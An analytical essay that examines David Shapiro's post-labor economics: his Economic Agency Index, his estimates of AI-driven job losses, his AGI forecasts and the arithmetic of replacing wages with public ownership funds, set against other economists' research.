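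His ideas about citizen power took longer to change. In the July 2025 six-step version, Shapiro argued that cash payments and wealth funds would not last unless citizens had a new way to force concessions from the powerful. He thought blockchain could provide it. Governments would record their spending where anyone could check it, and "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically, would pay dividends without a politician's approval. People would organise through decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online cooperatives whose rules are written in software. They would also form data unions to bargain with technology companies over personal information.

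In the November newsletter, he compared the features of blockchain with those of labor and called it "the perfect alternative to labor power". The comparison fails on the most important point. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, but nobody needs citizens to keep a ledger the way factories once needed workers. A public record can expose a corrupt official, but police and courts still have to act on it. Some of his examples, such as India's UPI and Brazil's Pix, don't depend on blockchain. They are fast payment systems that banks and public authorities helped to build, so they offer citizens convenience more than independence from the state.

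Shapiro acknowledged some of the problems in July 2025, noting that wealthy token holders could dominate a DAO and that hackers had already robbed some DAOs. In the May 2025 lecture, he had said that democracy and policy reform had to come first. In the first part of the July 2026 interview, he doesn't mention blockchain and relies on voting shares, constitutional protection and the bargaining power that local governments have when a company wants to build a data center. A state can stop a project by refusing a building permit. This is the most convincing replacement for the strike in any version of his programme, although it belongs to governments and works best before construction starts.

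### The Economic Agency Index

Shapiro wants to measure whether a place is replacing wages with ownership or with dependence. His proposed Economic Agency Index uses the shares of household income that come from each source:

index = capital share + β × wage share − transfer share

He would then rescale the result to run from 0 to 100. The weight β is positive but less than one, so wages count in a region's favor, though less than capital income does. He weights them less because he expects automation to make wages unreliable. In May 2025 he called the formula provisional and had not settled on a value for β. He said he was working with a few people on a public dashboard.

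Suppose the average household in a county has an income of $80,000, made up of $56,000 in wages, $12,000 in capital income and $12,000 in transfers. Wages then fall to $40,000, leaving $16,000 to replace. The table sets β to 0.5 and uses a scale on which a county scores 0 if all its income comes from transfers and 100 if it all comes from capital.

| Case | Wages | Capital income | Transfers | Index |
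|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $56,000 (70%) | $12,000 (15%) | $12,000 (15%) | 67.5 |
| Transfers replace the lost wages | $40,000 (50%) | $12,000 (15%) | $28,000 (35%) | 52.5 |
| Capital income replaces them | $40,000 (50%) | $28,000 (35%) | $12,000 (15%) | 72.5 |
| Nothing replaces them | $40,000 (62.5%) | $12,000 (18.75%) | $12,000 (18.75%) | 65.6 |

The household has the same $80,000 to spend whether transfers or capital income replace the lost wages. Shapiro prefers capital income because a government could withdraw the extra $16,000 in transfers, and because shares can carry voting rights. With β at 0.5, capital income has to replace three-quarters of the lost wages, or $12,000, to keep the score unchanged.

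The last row shows a serious flaw in the index, which measures only proportions. If nothing replaces the wages, the household loses a fifth of its income, yet its score barely falls. A household that is left poorer therefore scores much better than one supported by transfers. Shapiro does say that officials should use several measures together, and the index would make little sense without total income beside it.

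Counties with many retirees pose a different problem. Few residents earn wages and many live on Social Security, so such a county can look like one where machines have taken the jobs. If the retirees are rich and receive plenty of dividends and interest, it can instead look like a success for post-labor economics. Automation may have nothing to do with either result. *Great Transfermation*, a report on county incomes from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, combined Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) figures with census data on residents aged 65 and over. Shapiro plans to use BEA data too, and could make a similar adjustment for age. He would also need another source for capital gains, which he counts as property income but the BEA leaves out of personal income.

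The measure is also an average, so a county with one billionaire and thousands of poor families could get an excellent score. Shapiro therefore proposes a companion measure, the Inclusive Capital Income Ratio, which would use Federal Reserve and tax data to show how widely households share capital income. It may be the more useful of the two, since the purpose of his programme is to spread ownership.

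### What he borrowed and what he added

Shapiro acknowledges the earlier writers he draws on. He cites John Maynard Keynes, who warned in 1930 of technological unemployment and imagined a 15-hour working week by 2030. His proposed taxes on data centers extend an idea from Henry George, the nineteenth-century American writer who wanted to tax the value of land because its owners profit from a scarce location. He credits baby bonds to the economists Darrick Hamilton and William Darity, and notes that the French economist Thomas Piketty has proposed a similar payment of capital to young adults.

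The central proposal also predates Shapiro. Louis Kelso, the American lawyer who devised the employee stock ownership plan, argued in the 1950s that machines were doing more and more of the work and that ordinary people therefore needed to own capital. Shapiro describes his scheme as a way of organising policies that governments and companies have already tried.

Shapiro's own contribution is mostly in how he combines existing ideas. He ranks policies by how much they leave people dependent on the government, and he insists that a plan to replace wages must also replace the power to strike. He also created the Economic Agency Index, though it has the flaws described above. He asks what people could do if someone decided to take their income away, while many advocates of a basic income stop at ensuring everyone has enough to live on. He has given several different answers since 2024.

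## The disputed points: job losses, dates and household ownership

How much those answers matter depends on how fast machines are replacing people and whether shares could pay as much as a job. Shapiro has given figures and dates that other people can check.

### Have people already lost work for good?

In August 2025, Shapiro said he had evidence that 300,000 to 500,000 American jobs had been lost that year "due to AI and automation". Employers had attributed fewer than 30,000 layoffs to AI by then. According to the summary in Personal Learnings, he inferred the rest from three trends: output was growing faster than hours worked, workers' share of national income was falling, and more people had given up looking for a job.

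All three can happen without AI. Output per hour rises in most years, so the estimate depends on how much growth he treats as normal. The US has about 159 million payroll jobs. Misjudging normal productivity growth by a quarter of a percentage point would raise or lower his estimate by about 400,000 lost jobs, which is the middle of his range.

In February 2026 he made a new estimate that AI had eliminated, or stopped firms from creating, a total of 200,000 to 300,000 jobs in all of 2025. This is lower than his earlier estimate for just the first seven months of that year, though the earlier figure also included other kinds of automation.

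One of his two new methods resembles the way epidemiologists estimate excess deaths. He took the layoffs of 2025, subtracted the yearly average for 2017 to 2019, and then subtracted those he could explain by federal cuts, tariffs or high interest rates. He attributed the remaining 150,000 to 230,000 to AI. The blogger Vishal, in *AI Automation and the Labor Market 2025-2026*, called this badly reasoned, because the economy has changed in many other ways since 2019 and an unexplained layoff wasn't necessarily caused by AI. The objection is sound, and it also applies to the second method, which looks for jobs missing from a growing economy. The two results agree, but he reached both by attributing the unexplained remainder to AI.

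Vishal does accept that the official counts may be too low. Amazon described its cut of 16,000 corporate jobs as restructuring, but it probably made the cut partly so that a flatter company could make better use of AI.

Shapiro thinks employers hide layoffs caused by AI because admitting to them would invite congressional hearings. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, suspects that employers overstate them. He told Fortune (2026) that companies announcing AI layoffs often only hope that AI will cover the work, and that they mention AI because they think investors want to hear it. Both motives are plausible, so employers' own figures could be too high or too low.

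One such figure comes from the recruiting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts announced job cuts by the reason the employer gives. The other is a longer count by Goldman Sachs, which Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

| Estimate | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000–500,000 (Shapiro, August 2025) | January–July 2025 | Jobs he infers were lost to AI and other automation |
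| 200,000–300,000 (Shapiro, February 2026) | All of 2025 | Jobs he infers AI eliminated or kept firms from creating |
| 54,836 (Challenger) | All of 2025 | Announced cuts that employers attributed to AI |
| 208,000 (Goldman Sachs) | May 2023–October 2026 | Layoffs that companies attributed to AI |

Goldman's count can't confirm or refute Shapiro's, because it covers three and a half years and leaves out jobs that firms quietly decided not to fill. It also leaves out jobs that AI creates, though Goldman separately estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 above trend.

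US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, although hiring had stalled. That rate rules out mass unemployment but is consistent with Shapiro's estimate, because another 500,000 people out of work would raise it by only about 0.3 points. His estimate is also too small to show that work is ending, since American employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month.

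A more useful comparison is between workers whose tasks AI can do and workers whose tasks it can't. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, found that unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the most exposed fifth of workers, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Researchers from the Budget Lab at Yale, writing for Brookings, found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT came out. The federal figures in JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data* look worse. Employment in 17 exposed occupations fell by 1.6% in a year, and customer service lost about 130,000 jobs. But that group leaves out medical secretaries, an exposed occupation that was still benefiting from demand for healthcare.

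Shapiro's best evidence concerns people starting their careers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Brynjolfsson also runs a dashboard built on payroll records for 4.6 million workers, and he told Fortune (2026) in June that whatever the effect is, "it's not going away". The 19% is a gap between groups, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers have lost their jobs. It does fit Shapiro's idea that firms are cutting entry-level hiring rather than firing existing staff.

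In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the economist Gad Levanon finds a much larger shortfall. By early 2026, employment in finance, information and professional services was about 3 million below its pre-pandemic trend. Shapiro similarly notes in *The next 36 months will be WILD* that white-collar employment peaked in November 2022. But OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, and interest rates had been rising steeply since the spring, so AI can't have started the shortfall, though it may have widened it later.

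None of this shows that the losses are permanent. Shapiro thinks they are because he believes automation has been destroying more jobs than it creates for decades. But American payrolls grew from about 90 million jobs in 1979, when factory employment peaked, to about 159 million in 2025, faster than the population grew. He cites the fall in labor force participation among men of prime working age, from about 97% in 1953 to 89% in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the rate for women of that age rose from under 40% to about 78%.

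Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) start from a fact that Shapiro also uses, the fall in farm work from about 40% of American jobs in 1900 to under 2% today. They point out that mechanization also made factory workers more productive and so created factory jobs. They found that the mix of occupations changed less between 1990 and 2017 than at any time in nearly 150 years, which is hard to reconcile with a decline of labor that began in the 1950s and has accelerated since.

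### The manufacturing figure

Shapiro supports his history with the claim that automation, not trade, caused 87 to 88% of US manufacturing job losses between 2000 and 2010. The figure matches one in *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (2015), by Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University. The paper attributes almost 88% of the losses to productivity growth, which is a broader category than automation.

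Hicks and Devaraj calculated that American factories would have needed 20.9 million workers to make their 2010 output at the productivity of 2000. The factories employed only 12.1 million, and Hicks and Devaraj attributed the gap to higher productivity. Their accounting doesn't identify why productivity rose. If a company moves its most labor-intensive work to China and keeps the rest, its output per American worker goes up even if it installs no new robots.

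Susan Houseman of the Upjohn Institute, an employment research center, identified another problem in her 2018 paper *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*. Much of the measured growth came from the computer industry, where statisticians count a faster chip as more output. A factory that makes the same number of better chips therefore looks far more productive, even if it has automated nothing. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues (2016) estimated that Chinese imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. Their total includes jobs outside manufacturing, so it can't simply replace the Ball State figure. Automation did eliminate some factory jobs, but Shapiro has no good evidence that it accounts for seven out of eight of the lost jobs.

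Economists are therefore still arguing about a shock that is more than 20 years old. The Argument makes the same point about AI, since monthly job figures don't show why employment changed. To settle whether AI displaces people permanently, researchers would have to compare similar firms that did and didn't adopt it, and follow individual workers for years. It would support Shapiro if the graduates who struggled to find work in 2024 were still behind at 30, or if the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with jobs fell and stayed down through an economic recovery. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil recommends two steps that would be useful whether or not Shapiro is right: collecting better data now and testing wage insurance, which partly compensates people whose new job pays less than their old one.

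### How soon?

In 2023, Shapiro predicted on YouTube that AGI would arrive within 18 months, which people usually report as September 2024. In February 2024 he was still counting down, with seven months to go. People usually repeat the date without defining AGI, so nobody can score the forecast precisely, but it was wrong by the common definition. The main release in September 2024 was OpenAI's o1-preview, which was good at difficult science and mathematics questions but couldn't have done an ordinary office job.

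On 13 September 2024, Shapiro argued that OpenAI had repackaged a three-year-old technique at about 100 times the cost and had run out of real breakthroughs. Eleven days later he wrote that all the evidence pointed to an intelligence explosion, because computing power and other inputs to AI were still growing exponentially. The posts don't strictly contradict each other, since one company can stall while the field advances, but they would have confused anyone relying on him for a date that month.

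Shapiro has since given up on the term AGI. In October 2025 he called it useless for businesses, and by February 2026 he considered the debate about it "almost entirely useless", because AI already outperformed most professionals in most cognitive domains. He has a point, since employers care whether software can do the job, not whether it counts as AGI. But this view is also convenient for him, because he had earlier predicted a date for AGI.

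A forecast from September 2025 is easier to check. It uses a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, based on how long a task would take a skilled person. Shapiro expected that by mid-2027 models would succeed half the time on 850-hour tasks, which is about five months of full-time work. By 2028, he expected them to do the same on tasks of about 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work.

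In February 2026, Shapiro put the current level at 14 hours and wrote that it was doubling every four to seven months. Going from 14 hours to 850 takes about six doublings, so at that pace models would reach 850 hours between early 2028 and the middle of 2029, later than his earlier forecast of mid-2027. He can reply that he expects the doublings to speed up, but his forecast then depends on that acceleration. He had fitted the curve with the help of a chatbot, whose output included a warning that the extrapolation was physically implausible.

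Shapiro expects a post-labor economy much later than AGI. In July 2025, he predicted it would arrive between 2040 and 2060, because he expects security reviews, legal liability and wary finance departments to delay the use of AGI. In February 2026 he thought large companies would need at least 18 months to adopt AI agents. He also told The Jim Rutt Show that once thinking is cheap, energy and materials become the limits.

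Even so, the window is hard to pin down. In the same passage, he writes that machines could automate up to 40% of jobs in rich countries by 2050. An economy in which most jobs survive isn't post-labor in any ordinary sense. In January 2026 he described a more extreme end point, with only about 12 to 15% of people in the labor force. A reader in 2050 could cite almost any outcome between those two as support for Shapiro.

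Shapiro predicted AGI too early, but most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have strong records on other subjects, and the general public did worst. AI experts also underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd was more bullish than most and expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

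This gives some support to Shapiro's complaint, in an April 2026 post, that academic studies of AI describe models that are out of date by the time anyone reads the studies. He named Acemoglu among the researchers he meant. The complaint is fair for an experiment with an old chatbot, but much weaker for payroll records, which are up to date and reflect the effects of whatever AI employers are using.

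Mathematics problems also have clear right answers, and most jobs don't. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, treats the gap between AI's performance on clearly defined tasks and on messy work as one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Some of the best attempts to measure this gap are unusual experiments, including a real cafe and a shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Shapiro's window will look reasonable or even late if such businesses start to run well for a year without help, but 2040 will look too soon if they keep needing help while AI keeps beating benchmarks.

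### Could ownership replace wages?

Paying $20,000 a year to each of 130 million American households would take $2.6 trillion a year, only about a fifth of what Americans earn in wages and salaries. A fund that paid out 4% a year would need $65 trillion in assets to cover this. The whole US stock market is worth about $70 trillion, so the fund would have to own 93% of it.

Shapiro proposes a cap of 10%. A stake of that size would be worth $7 trillion and, at a 4% yield, would pay about $2,150 per household a year. Under his plan the stake grows by one percentage point a year, so the first year's payment would be about $215. A 4% yield is generous if the fund never sells shares, because large American companies pay dividends of only a little over 1% of their share price. At 1.2%, the full 10% stake would pay each household about $650 a year.

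Shapiro says of wealth funds, baby bonds, employee ownership and UBI that "none of them solve it on their own", and he wants national, state and local versions of many schemes at once. He also expects automation to make companies far more profitable. For a 10% stake to pay $20,000 per household at 4%, the market would have to grow to $650 trillion. If share prices rose by 7% a year above inflation, well above their historical pace, that would take 33 years, until 2059, which is just inside his window.

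Higher profits would replace only a small part of lost wages, because a fund that owned a tenth of the companies would get at most a tenth of the gain. If automation moved $5 trillion a year from wages to profits, households would lose about $38,500 each on average, and the fund could return about $3,850 of that. The rest would go to existing shareholders, and the richest tenth of households own close to 90% of the shares that American households hold. A tax can take a much larger share of profits. The federal corporate tax rate is already 21%, so a company that handed over shares in place of its taxes could end up contributing less.

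Lower prices would make $20,000 go further, though less so for housing, since Shapiro expects land and lumber to stay scarce.

His most ambitious answer is a March 2026 plan for a "universal high income" that combines eight measures. As Personal Learnings summarises it, the plan would more than double the median household income, to about $140,000. The Census Bureau put the median at about $83,700 in 2024, so $140,000 would be an increase of about two-thirds rather than a doubling. Giving every household the difference of about $56,300 would cost about $7.3 trillion a year even if no wages were lost, compared with total federal spending of about $7 trillion in 2025. Replacing lost wages as well would cost more.

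Alaska's Permanent Fund holds more than $80 billion, or roughly $110,000 for each resident, after almost 50 years of oil money. In 2025 it paid each eligible resident $1,000, because the state spends most of what it draws from the fund on running the government. Shapiro's national fund would face the same competition between dividends and government spending.

Some economists share his starting point. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. People may still have jobs, but their pay settles at the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and labor's share of national income falls toward zero. Workers wouldn't necessarily become poorer. If labor's share fell from 60% to 6% while the economy grew tenfold, total wages would be unchanged, though the owners of computers would be far richer.

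In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026) would raise revenue from taxes instead of shares. As wages shrink, governments would at first rely on taxing what people consume. That would stop working if AI systems began to use most of the economy's resources themselves, and governments would then have to tax capital, which would slow growth somewhat. Consumption taxes have an advantage over Shapiro's fund because they raise money immediately and don't require the government to own anything.

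In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel favor a steeply progressive tax on capital. They argue that once machines can fully replace workers, people who start with more capital will keep pulling ahead. Because capital can move abroad, they think countries would have to coordinate the tax. Shapiro's fund has the same problem. It would get no new shares from a company that left, and a country that didn't ask for shares could attract new companies.

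A tax-funded payment would leave people dependent on the government, which is what Shapiro most wants to avoid. Other writers arrived at that worry independently. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in states whose rulers live on resource revenue and have little reason to invest in their people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to take part. If AI takes over those roles, people could gradually lose influence even if no machine ever rebels.

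*Gradual Disempowerment* supports Shapiro's diagnosis more than his remedy. It predicts that losses of influence will reinforce one another, with companies that don't need workers shaping laws that then favor those companies. That makes timing as important as the size of the fund, because citizens would have to secure large stakes while governments still depend on their work and taxes.
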